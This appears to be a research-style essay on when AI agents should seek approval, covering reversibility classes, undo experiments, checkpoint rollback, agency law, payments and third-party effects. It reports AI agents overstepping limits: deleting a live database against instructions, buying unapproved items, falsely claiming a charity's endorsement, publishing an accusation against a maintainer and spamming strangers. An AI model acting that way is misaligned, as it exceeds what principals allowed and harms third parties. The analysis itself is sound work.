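These definitions also don't specify who must be able to undo the action. In classical AI planning, according to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. But only a database administrator with access to last night's backup might be able to carry out that sequence. Similarly, Zhai and colleagues' definition of "reversible" requires an inverse action, but not that the agent or its user be allowed to perform it. For instance, if an agent removes its user's administrator rights, another administrator can easily restore them,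 but the user can't.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify an action's reversibility relative to a particular actor, the permissions that actor already has and the recovery tools available. They use five classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | Name | When it applies | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
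| R1 | Restorable | The earlier state is on record, the actor can write it back, and no outsider has observed the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and passwords | Ask every time |
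| R4 | Irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect beyond recall or compensation | Never act autonomously |

An action with several effects goes into the highest class that applies, and an unfamiliar tool counts as R4 unless its maker supplies labels that the system trusts. A user can still authorise an R4 action explicitly.

The boundary between R1 and R2 corresponds to the difference between rollback and compensation. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

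1. **A record of the earlier state.** The record must be complete, and it must come from a version history or a copy made before the action.
2. **Authority to write it back.** The actor must already have permission to restore the earlier state without anyone else's help.
3. **No outside observer.** Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the first requirement and fail the other two. Suppose an agent changes a customer's address by mistake and the log keeps the old one. Reading the log doesn't give the agent permission to change the address back, and it doesn't bring back a parcel the warehouse has already sent to the wrong house.

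Few tools seem to meet all three requirements. Waghmare and Sufi compiled draft ratings for 536 tools and put only 31 in R1. Sufi then reviewed those 31 and kept one there, moving 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4. The review wasn't independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI model had suggested. But Waghmare and Sufi say the disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it, so the same tool could get a different rating depending on those assumptions.

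### Undoing edits to files

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular ways of undoing an action work. For files, they tried three recovery methods in four situations, using four versions of a small text that differed in their characters and line endings, which gave 48 observations.

When nobody had changed the file after the agent's edit, all three methods restored the original text in all four versions. The results differed when another person had since edited a separate paragraph:

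- Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work in 4 of 4 cases.
- A cautious method, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since, did nothing in 4 of 4 cases. This kept the later work but also left the agent's edit in place.
- A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in 4 of 4 cases.

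When the later edit was on the same line as the agent's, the merge also stopped and left the file unchanged, while restoring the whole file erased the later work again. In the fourth situation, the software couldn't save a copy first, so it didn't apply the agent's edit.

Restoring a file to exactly how it was before the agent touched it would pass an obvious test of reversibility, even if that erased a colleague's later work. Gray had warned about the same problem in databases. Suppose an account holds $100, one transaction adds $50, and another adds $20. If the system undoes the first by writing back the old value of $100, it wipes out the second. Subtracting $50 instead leaves the correct balance of $120, because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. A merge does something similar for text, but unlike additions, two edits to the same line can conflict.

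An agent that plans to rely on a backup needs to know who else uses the file. A backup of a private notes file may be enough for months, but restoring a shared document becomes riskier with each change that other people make.

### Undoing changes in Git and SQLite

Programmers often use Git, a version-control system, to save snapshots called commits. The usual way to undo the latest commit is a "soft reset", which moves the project's history back one step but leaves the files unchanged. Waghmare and Sufi had rated making a commit R1 because this command can undo it. They tried each Git and SQLite scenario with two sample texts.

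The reset worked after an ordinary commit. But with both samples, when the programmer had been partway through merging two lines of work, the reset restored the files and lost the markers recording that a merge was in progress. The programmer would see the right text and might not notice that the markers were missing.

The result was worse when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's. Moving the history back one commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. A version of the command that first checked for newer commits stopped when it found the colleague's.

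In SQLite, a small database program, the natural way to undo creating a table is to delete it, and that usually worked. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite had also created an internal table, which remained, empty, after the deletion. Most users would accept this leftover table, so creating a table fits R2 better than R1. If someone had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row too, even though the database then matched its original state.

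A command's name can also mislead. SQLite has a ROLLBACK command, but it had no effect after the agent's update because the tool had made the change final before returning control. The researchers could restore the old value only if they had saved it in advance and nobody had changed the same row since.

### Closing a browser tab

Closing a tab may discard an unfinished message. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, closed the tab, and tried to recover the text. They used two drafts with each kind of editor and repeated every test once.

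| Editor and storage | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Restoring the tab, Chromium and Firefox | Restoring the tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, unsaved | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved for the session | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, autosaved on the computer | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
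| Rich-text editor, unsaved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The results changed again when the researchers restarted Chromium and Firefox. Restarting with the same user profile kept the autosaved draft but lost the unsaved one, while restarting with a separate profile lost both. A single reversibility label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong for some pages or recovery routes. An agent could instead leave the tab open, which preserved the draft in every test of that option.

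All these tests used invented files and drafts, and the researchers chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery. A result of 4 of 4 therefore doesn't show how often undoing fails in ordinary use, especially as the four files were nearly identical. The other person's changes always came after the agent's, so the tests don't cover simultaneous changes. The researchers also operated Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference. The tests are more useful as counterexamples, because one case in which the standard command removes a colleague's commit is enough to show that an undo command doesn't always make an action safe.

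### Why rewinding an agent doesn't recall its messages

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that it can return to after an error. A checkpoint may include the conversation and local files, but it doesn't include other people's inboxes. If a user rewinds an agent to a point before it sent an email, the recipient still has the email, but the agent no longer has a record of sending it and may send it again.

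*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob another $500. Banks often prevent this by using a unique reference for each payment, so that a repeated request with the same reference has no effect. A conventional program can resend the same reference, but a language model writes its request again from scratch and may generate a new reference, in which case the bank treats the request as a separate payment.

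In a test with Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, all 10 runs that returned to a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the 10 runs without checkpoints. Each checkpoint was deliberately placed just before the payment, so the result shows that returning to a checkpoint can duplicate a payment, but not how often this happens to ordinary users.

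Rewinding can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In another example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. An employee lets the agent delete it, rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval, and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion went through in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but it failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

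The researchers found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including repeated charges and resent emails. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that rewinding can't undo effects on outside systems.

Approval alone doesn't solve this. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks that can pause an agent while a person decides. When several copies of a program resumed the same paused task at once, the action happened once for every copy in 36 of 40 conditions, so a person who approved one email could have sent several.

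*Cordon* (2026) proposes a system that rolls back local changes but holds outside effects, such as messages, until it has checked the whole task. Once the system releases a message, it can only keep a record of it or try to compensate for it. Even basic recovery tools seem rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

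### Measuring lost options

Classifying an action as irreversible gives little information about the size of the loss, since deleting one irreplaceable file and deleting a hundred are both irreversible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tried to measure the difference in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They trained simple simulated agents with rewards, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when an action left the agent with fewer options.

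Their measure compares the current state, *s*, with a baseline state, *s*′, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

d(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *S* is the set of all possible states, and the sum runs over every state *x*. R(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability of ever reaching *x*. The result is the average loss of access across all states, so it is zero if the agent can still reach everything it could have reached from the baseline.

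Suppose a computer holds two files, and the agent can delete them but can't restore them. Each file is either present or deleted, so there are four possible states. With both files present, the agent can reach all four. After it deletes one, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5, the share of states it can no longer reach. After it deletes both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. If it could restore both files from a bin, the penalty would be zero. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state, would give the maximum penalty of 1 for deleting either one file or both.

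The measure doesn't grow in proportion to the loss. In this example, deleting *k* files gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2*ᵏ*, so the first file accounts for half the maximum penalty and the next 99 together add no more than the other half. The measure also treats all states as equally valuable, so a family photograph counts the same as a shopping list. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about.

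The new penalty worked well in a small test in which the agent had to push a box out of its way. An agent with the simpler penalty took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it got stuck. An agent with the new penalty took a slightly longer route and left the box where the agent could still move it.

The choice of baseline mattered just as much. In another test, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and eating it is irreversible. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it. It didn't interfere when the baseline was what would have happened if it had done nothing. Preventing every irreversible change would be a bad goal, because many of those changes are for other people to decide.

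An exact calculation requires knowing how easily the agent can get from every state to every other, which isn't practical outside small grid worlds, according to the paper. If each file can be either present or deleted, two files have four possible states and 40 files have more than a trillion. R also describes which states the agent can reach, and its user may not be able to reach the same states without it. To account for a sent email, the states would have to include what the recipient now knows.

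### Other people in the definition

Deleting a public post can return the contents of the principal's computer and accounts to their "earlier state", but Waghmare and Sufi also require that no outsider has observed the change. They class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the agent can delete the stored copy. The recovery window for a post closes when the first person reads it, which might take ten seconds or a week, and the agent usually can't tell when that happens.

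They make an exception for notifications that are only a by-product of an action. If an agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar and the calendar automatically emails 30 people, the action's class depends on whether the agent can move the meeting back, even though those people may have seen the change and some may have rearranged their day. Applying the observer requirement strictly would leave hardly any change to a shared system in R1, which may be why they made the exception. They acknowledge that the line between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs to be clearer.

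Irreversibility and effects on third parties partly overlap as reasons for an agent to ask before acting. A message to a stranger is irreversible largely because the stranger has read it and can't be made to forget it. The same is true of the emails that OpenAI and Anthropic give as examples of irreversible actions.

The overlap is only partial. An agent can destroy the only copy of a private photograph without any outsider noticing. The observer requirement also depends on whether other people have seen a change, not on whether it harmed them or they agreed to it. A stranger who notices a spelling mistake on a web page before the agent corrects it is an outside observer, and so is a stranger who reads a customer's medical records.

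## When does an action bind the person it is done for?

When the agent in the laptop example orders a refundable replacement in its principal's name, the principal owes the shop money. Restoring a backup can't remove that debt, which lasts until somebody cancels the order.

Three kinds of action can bind a principal:

- **Taking on a legal obligation.** The agent accepts an offer, places an order or clicks to agree to terms.
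- **Transferring money.** The agent pays someone, who may then be entitled to keep the money.
- **Making a statement for the principal.** The agent tells the shop that the principal would accept a partial refund, or tells a host that the principal is coming to dinner.

An assistant can create an obligation for its user by slightly misreading a request. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, recounts how the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table, which left Yeh with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved.

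Binding statements are harder to identify. Another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, said that Instinct had sent an email for her without asking her. She called the email innocuous, but Vogel still considers it a breach of trust. If every message that people attribute to the principal counted as binding, nearly all correspondence would count. A narrower test is whether the recipient could reasonably act on the message as a commitment. An offer to accept $200 passes that test, but a question about opening hours doesn't.

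### How one person's act commits another

The law of agency deals with people who act for others, such as an assistant who orders office supplies. American courts often consult the Restatement of Agency, a summary of the case law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) describes actual and apparent authority as the two main sources of an agent's power.

An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way. The belief has to rest on what the principal has said or done. The principal need not have named the exact act. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of someone who has to send a package urgently and has no instructions about how. It concludes that this person probably had implied authority to use FedEx, although it was the expensive option.

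A human assistant told "Deal with this laptop, please" probably has implied authority to complain to the shop, but it's less clear that they have authority to buy a second laptop. Actual authority ends once the agent should realise that the principal would no longer agree, which can happen during the task. If the shop writes that the repaired laptop is ready, an assistant who was about to order a replacement should stop.

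According to OpenCasebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), actual authority requires the agent to reasonably believe it is authorized, while apparent authority requires the third party to reasonably believe so. In both cases the belief must be traceable to the principal. Suppose a manager tells a supplier, "My assistant handles our orders," and privately tells the assistant to spend no more than $500. If the assistant orders $800 of paper, the supplier can probably hold the manager to the order. Even if the manager fires the assistant, apparent authority lasts until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe in it.

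A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the principal is then bound as if the agent had been authorised all along, provided that the principal knows all the material facts and the approval is specific. Silence alone is not enough, but a court may infer consent if the principal knowingly keeps the benefits.

In one of DeMott's cases, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. A fund that protects lawyers' clients reimbursed the client, and the insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the $25,000. The court held that keeping the money did not clearly ratify the settlement, because the paperwork did not inform the client that accepting the reimbursement would do so.

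Ratification lets a principal approve a deal after the agent has made it, but DeMott points out that relying on this instead of asking first is unfair to the other party. The principal gets a free option and can wait to see whether prices fall before deciding whether to keep the deal. Meanwhile, the seller may have turned other buyers away.

### When the agent is software

These rules are hard to apply to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents under common law. It also quotes Simon Chesterman's objection that agency stops being useful where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so applying this rule strictly could leave a shop unpaid whenever an AI agent did something strange.

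Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by attributing the software's acts directly to a person. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers contracts formed by "electronic agents". *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) reports that 49 jurisdictions have adopted the Act. According to *Anumati* (2026), the Act makes these contracts binding on the human principal even if that person doesn't know about them.

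UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that states can enact. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, they follow it. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome doesn't by itself change this. The words "for that purpose" leave some room for argument, because a user who told an agent only to search could say that they weren't using it to buy anything.

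UNCITRAL also offers states an optional rule for unexpected actions. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If an agent orders 400 laptops for delivery to a small flat, the shop should suspect a mistake, so the user could probably escape the contract. But if the agent orders one laptop of the wrong model, the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake and can rely on the order.

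A human assistant who exceeds their authority breaches a duty to the principal, who may then have a claim against the assistant. An AI agent can't compensate anyone, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that existing US law can't hold one legally responsible. The loss falls instead on the user, the shop, a payment company or the agent's developer. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Until the law settles this, asking first protects the user from a loss they may be unable to recover.

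### Why a promise is not like a file

The law sets out when a principal is bound but not what being bound consists of. Philosophers have studied the second question mainly through promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes several competing accounts, two of which are useful here.

Joseph Raz treats promising as a normative power, an ability to change people's rights and duties by an act intended to change them. A person who promises to pay someone $200 gives them a claim to the money. David Hume had mocked the idea that an act of will could create an obligation, comparing it to transubstantiation. Raz answers that people have this power because it is valuable to have. It lets them commit themselves to others, and so cooperate and make joint plans.

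T. M. Scanlon explains promises through the expectations they create. Under his "Principle F", a person who has deliberately led someone else to expect something, knowing that the other person wants to be assured of it, must do it if both of them understand what is going on, unless there is a special justification for not doing it or the other person consents. Critics object that the account is circular, because people usually trust a promise because they think it creates an obligation, but Scanlon derives the obligation from the trust.

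On either account, the person who made a promise can't cancel it at will. Thomas Hobbes used this point to argue that nobody can be bound to themselves alone, because "he that can bind, can release". The principal can often restore a file without anyone else's help, but to withdraw a promise they must be released by the person who received it, who may prefer to keep the claim.

Suppose an agent writes to the shop at 9:00 accepting $200 as full compensation, then retracts the message at 9:05, before the shop has done anything. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who understands promises as invitations to rely on someone, would look for a loss to the shop and might find none. Scanlon requires only that the shop reasonably expected the settlement. On Raz's view, the shop already had a claim at 9:00. A fast retraction usually makes the dispute less expensive, but it doesn't restore the earlier state.

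Both Raz and Scanlon also require the promisor to intend something. A principal who never saw the 9:00 message didn't intend to give the shop a claim or an assurance, so it's hard to call the message the principal's own promise unless the principal had authorised the agent to make one. This is a good reason for the agent to ask beforehand, because the principal's approval makes the commitment theirs. Without that approval, the law may still hold the principal to the commitment to protect the shop.

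### Orders that bind but can be cancelled

People normally can't release themselves from a promise, but a right to cancel lets a buyer do so. In the European Union, a consumer who buys online from a business can withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason, according to the EU's *Returns*. The period starts on delivery for goods and when the parties make the contract for services. If a laptop arrives on 5 March, the buyer has until 19 March, or until the next working day if the 19th isn't a working day.

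The order binds the buyer from the start, even though the buyer can easily undo it. Cancelling usually costs the buyer a little, because the buyer pays the return postage unless the seller offered to pay or failed to mention the cost. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide an electronic withdrawal function, such as a button, as EAS Project's *EU Right of Withdrawal and the New Withdrawal Button Requirement* explains. An agent that can operate a browser could presumably press the button itself if its principal changed their mind.

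The right has many exceptions that an agent could easily miss. It doesn't cover plane tickets, hotel bookings or catering for specific dates, so it might not have helped Yeh with his dinner reservation. It doesn't cover goods made to the buyer's specifications, so choosing an engraved lid for the laptop could make the order final. It also doesn't cover purchases from private individuals. An agent looking for the lowest price on an online marketplace might therefore make a purchase that the buyer has no right to withdraw from. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) also excludes purchases at public auctions and sealed software that the buyer has opened.

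A consumer who buys a download or streamed content loses the 14-day right to withdraw once the seller begins supplying it, provided the consumer has expressly consented and acknowledged that the right will end. If an agent ticks the consent box to start a film, it binds the principal and gives up the right to withdraw in the same step. A rule that allowed any purchase with a 14-day withdrawal right would therefore have to make the agent stop at this box.

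Conversely, an action can be final without binding anyone. If an agent deletes the only copy of a family photograph, nobody gains a claim against the principal. Binding and irreversibility can therefore occur separately:

| | The principal can restore or cancel | The principal can't restore or cancel |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Ordering a standard laptop online from an EU business | Booking a non-refundable hotel room for a fixed date |
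| **Not binding** | Editing a private file with a saved earlier version | Deleting the only copy of a family photograph |

### Paying by card and by instant transfer

A purchase can be easier or harder to undo depending on how the agent pays. In the EU, an instant transfer in euros reaches the recipient within ten seconds at any time of day, according to the European Parliament's *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds*. The Atlanta Fed's *How do you say irrevocable* (2023) presents the finality of such payments as an advantage because the recipient can be certain of having the money. That finality also applies when an agent pays the wrong person.

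The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires banks to compare the recipient's name with the account before the payer authorises a transfer because, according to its recitals, the payer might not be able to recover the money before it reaches the other account. This check can catch a mistyped account number, but it can't detect that the agent is buying the wrong laptop from the intended shop.

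A sender's bank can still request the return of an instant transfer. Oracle's *Recall of SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, a manual for banking software, lists three grounds for a request: a duplicate payment, a technical problem and fraud. An agent's misunderstanding of its principal's instructions is not one of them.

Cardholders can dispute a charge, although the grounds differ between credit and debit cards, as PYMNTS reports. Disputes over agents' purchases can be hard to settle. Luitel describes one in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, and the AI company can show the instruction not to buy. Both records are accurate, but nothing connects the instruction to the charge. The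 retailer saw only a valid access token, a digital permission that the user might have granted weeks earlier.

Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* reports that US federal law protects consumers against "unauthorised" electronic transfers but doesn't entitle them to a refund if a scammer tricked them into authorising one. The shirt buyer authorised the agent but not the purchase, so it isn't obvious whether the payment counts as unauthorised.

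Buying a €900 laptop creates the same contract whether the agent pays by card or by instant transfer, and an EU buyer can withdraw within 14 days in both cases. If the buyer withdraws, the shop owes a refund even if the bank can't retrieve the original payment. The buyer is unlikely to get that refund from a fraudulent shop that has disappeared with the money, but a card dispute might still succeed. Payment companies can add refunds or dispute handling to instant transfers, so an agent can't judge the risk from the word "instant" alone.

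### Approving purchases in advance

A principal doesn't have to approve commitments one at a time. DeMott notes that consent can cover everything an agent does on the principal's behalf, and that even consent to a single transaction needn't specify its terms. In OpenAI's London trip example, agreeing on one budget replaces asking about each booking.

A useful spending cap has to count the whole obligation and add up separate purchases. A limit of $100 per purchase, with no overall limit, allows 20 purchases totaling $2,000. A subscription at $30 a month also passes that limit, but a 24-month contract commits the principal to $720. EU banks must let users set a daily or per-transaction limit on their instant transfers, which controls how fast money leaves the account but not what the principal has agreed to pay later.

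An agent can commit its principal to something without spending money. *Anumati* describes how agents that call other online services commit their principals to those services' terms, which might cover how long the agent can store the results or whether it can share them. The terms can change while the agent keeps working under the old ones. A spending cap wouldn't prevent any of this, so a principal who cares about such terms would have to set separate limits on them.

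The effect of a cap also depends on who enforces it. If only the agent knows about a $500 limit, a shop may still be entitled to payment for an $800 order, as in the case of the manager and the supplier. If the bank enforces the limit, the payment won't go through, but the user may still owe the money. Luitel proposes a signed record that links the user's account, the agent and the task's limits, which the retailer could check before accepting an order. For the shirt, the limits might be 15 minutes of searching and no purchases. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* likewise argues that if authority could be verified, there would be less need to rely on apparent authority.

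According to Luitel, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026 would generally require agents with limited, revocable authority to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct a federal agency to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. However, it wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting the user's instructions to the records of the retailer and the payment service.

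### Is binding the reason to ask?

Binding explains why the agent should ask the principal rather than someone else who knows what he wants. Suppose the principal's sister knows for certain that he wants a non-refundable concert ticket, and tells the agent so. She may have removed any doubt about what he wants, but only he, or someone he has authorised, can take on the obligation to pay. Under a theory based purely on irreversible mistakes, her assurance would be nearly as good as his approval.

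Binding also explains why an agreed budget can replace confirmation, even for non-refundable tickets. But this is weaker evidence for the importance of binding than it seems, because a budget also makes the agent less likely to misunderstand, which lowers the expected loss from an irreversible mistake. The two explanations are hard to separate because actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. If the principal has knowingly accepted similar purchases before, that supports the belief.

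But a rule that an agent must ask only before binding someone would permit some of the worst mistakes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database despite the founder's repeated instructions not to change anything. The deletion exceeded the agent's authority, but it was not a commitment to anyone. Without those instructions, the rule would have given the agent no reason to stop.

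Disclosure causes a similar problem. Vogel observes that a mistaken purchase may be refundable, but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure. An agent that asked only before binding actions would ask before ordering a refundable $15 phone case, but could send the principal's medical history to an acquaintance without asking.

An agent that deletes customers' data or reveals a secret can expose its principal to a lawsuit, but the principal would be liable because the agent had caused harm, not because it had made a commitment. The Restatement deals with an employer's liability for such harm under separate rules. Stretching "binding" to cover anything for which the principal might have to answer would also still leave out the family photograph, since the principal can't sue themselves over it.

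Binding also does not account for harm to strangers. In another case from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the maintainer of a software project rejected a contribution because an AI agent had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. People might attribute the post to the agent's owner, so a broad definition of binding would give the agent a reason to ask the owner first. But that reason is to protect the owner's reputation, and the post would have harmed the maintainer just as much if the owner had approved it.

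## What changes when an action reaches people who never agreed to it?

When an agent asks before deleting a photograph or signing a contract, the person who answers is also the one the action could harm. The post about the software maintainer could have harmed him, but any request for confirmation would have gone to the agent's owner.

An agent's actions can reach third parties in at least four ways, and the agent dealing with the faulty laptop could reach them in all four.

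| Form | Laptop example | What the third party may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting someone | Sending the complaint to the shop | Time and attention |
| Disclosing information about them | Forwarding an employee's private mobile number to a friend | Control over who has it |
| Changing something they share | Moving the receipt out of a folder that a flatmate also uses | Time, or the use of the thing |
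| Publishing claims about them | Calling a named employee dishonest in a public review | Reputation |

An agent can disclose a secret about someone without contacting them, and that person may never find out. The same action can also take different forms that affect different people. AI Village, for example, is a project in which the non-profit Sage gives AI agents their own computers and open-ended goals. In late 2025, its agents emailed charities to promote a tool they had built for checking which benefits a person can claim. Heifer International declined twice. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how the agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes one version of the claim, in which Heifer's teams were using the tool to check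 more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

The charities that received these emails lost a little time. The agents also harmed Heifer by attaching its name to a product it had turned down. An unsubscribe link would have helped the recipients but not Heifer.

### What the principal's approval can't settle

The case for treating third parties separately is short:

1. A confirmation asks the principal and nobody else.
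2. The principal can accept risks to their own money, files and name.
3. Some protections belong to other people. If an employee has a claim not to be falsely called a thief, only the employee can give it up.
4. The principal's approval therefore gives the agent authority to act, but leaves the employee's claim as it was.
5. If that claim was the reason for caution, the agent needs another safeguard. It could limit how many messages it sends, disclose that an AI is writing, ask the third party, or refuse.

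The argument depends mostly on step 3, which applies only when the third party has a claim. A shop that sells laptops has no claim to be spared customers' complaints or accurate criticism, even if an honest review reduces its sales, so the principal's approval is enough in both cases. The argument doesn't require agreement from everyone an action affects, but it holds that where someone's agreement is needed, the principal can't give it for them. Anthropic's constitution likewise asks Claude to weigh the consent of the people at risk.

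Asking the principal to confirm a message can still help third parties indirectly, because the principal may notice that the draft is false or cruel and may have to answer for it later. But this depends on the principal's attention and goodwill. An angry customer might approve an accusation against an employee because it will hurt them.

### Thank-you emails on Christmas Day

On 22 December 2025, Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, asked its agents to spend the week doing as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) includes his message and a summary of the week by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may contain errors. According to the summary, Claude Haiku sent 24 thank-you emails on the first day and Claude Opus sent 11. By Christmas Day the count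 had reached 157 acts, but the agents had only one confirmed positive reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

One of the Christmas emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text-encoding standard UTF-8. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the project's public logs. Claude Opus found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change, which reveals the author's email. About six minutes after reporting that it had found the address, it had sent him six paragraphs of thanks for his work. A notice at the bottom said he was dealing with an AI system and that the project published its conversations online by default.

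Opus then confirmed that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59, and started looking for the next recipient. Neither check concerned whether Pike would want the email. He was furious and said so publicly. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python and had received a similar note, replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, another developer, told the agents that spamming people wasn't a kindness.

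Nobody had approved the email to Pike, but a lack of authority explains little of what went wrong. The organisers had asked for as many kind acts towards people as possible, and thanking strangers was a natural way to comply. Even if Binksmith had read and approved the email, Pike would have received the same one.

Permanence doesn't explain much either. The agents couldn't recall the email, but Pike would probably have been just as angry at one that deleted itself after an hour. The email also committed the organisers to nothing. The objection was almost entirely to the experience of receiving it, which makes it a much clearer example of an effect on third parties than a complaint to a shop.

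We can't tell from this case how often people mind such messages. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that some recipients experienced the thank-you emails as spam, and describes the project's events as proof that certain behaviour can happen, not as measurements. Most recipients seem to have said nothing, and they may have liked the emails, been annoyed by them or never read them.

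Binksmith responded by telling the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and on 26 December he also barred them from commenting or proposing code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He told Willison that the emails had probably wasted little time, but conceded that he should have introduced the email rule sooner, when the agents were writing to charities. Willison objected more broadly to agents contacting strangers without human review, and argued that a human should still decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

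The organisers later adopted something similar. By June 2026, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, agents had to submit the recipient and text for approval before contacting a person or posting on a site meant for people. They could still reply freely to anyone who had written to them. The organisers approved a request only if they expected the message to be of substantial value to the recipient.

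This differs from an ordinary confirmation because the principal has to judge whether the recipient would benefit, rather than whether they themselves want the email sent. Under that test, Binksmith could have turned down the note to Pike even though it served the week's goal. The recipient still hasn't consented, and the organisers could guess wrong about the benefit, as the agents did.

### Why people may write to strangers

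People write to strangers every day without permission. They have to, because asking for permission would itself mean writing to a stranger. If a student may write to an author she admires, it isn't obvious why an agent shouldn't be allowed to do it for her.

The student's permission depends on her relationship to the author, her purpose and the number of messages she sends. A customer can complain to a shop because the shop sold them something. A job applicant can write to an employer, but would be a nuisance if they sent the same letter to all 400 employees. People rarely have to enforce the limit on volume, because writing takes effort. Someone who spends 20 minutes on each thank-you letter will probably choose the recipients with some care. When an agent writes the letters, effort no longer limits how many are sent, and no other limit replaces it.

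In *ai promotion*, Sloan draws the line in about the same place, accepting cold emails that are sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal but objecting to bots that write flattering messages while posing as their users. Such messages raise the "noise floor", so people with something real to say find it harder to get a reply. Thank-you letters are also welcome partly because somebody gave up time to write them. Willison thinks thank-you notes from AI systems can't feel meaningful. If that's right, automation makes it easier to send more notes that mean less to the people who receive them.

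Limiting how many emails each agent can send would help only partly. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to read and delete an unwanted email. If 1,000 agents each send one to the same programmer, the programmer loses more than eight hours. Agents may well choose the same people. Opus had written to the language designer Anders Hejlsberg and to van Rossum before it wrote to Pike, and it was considering the creators of JavaScript and Linux next. Any agent told to thank great programmers could come up with a similar list.

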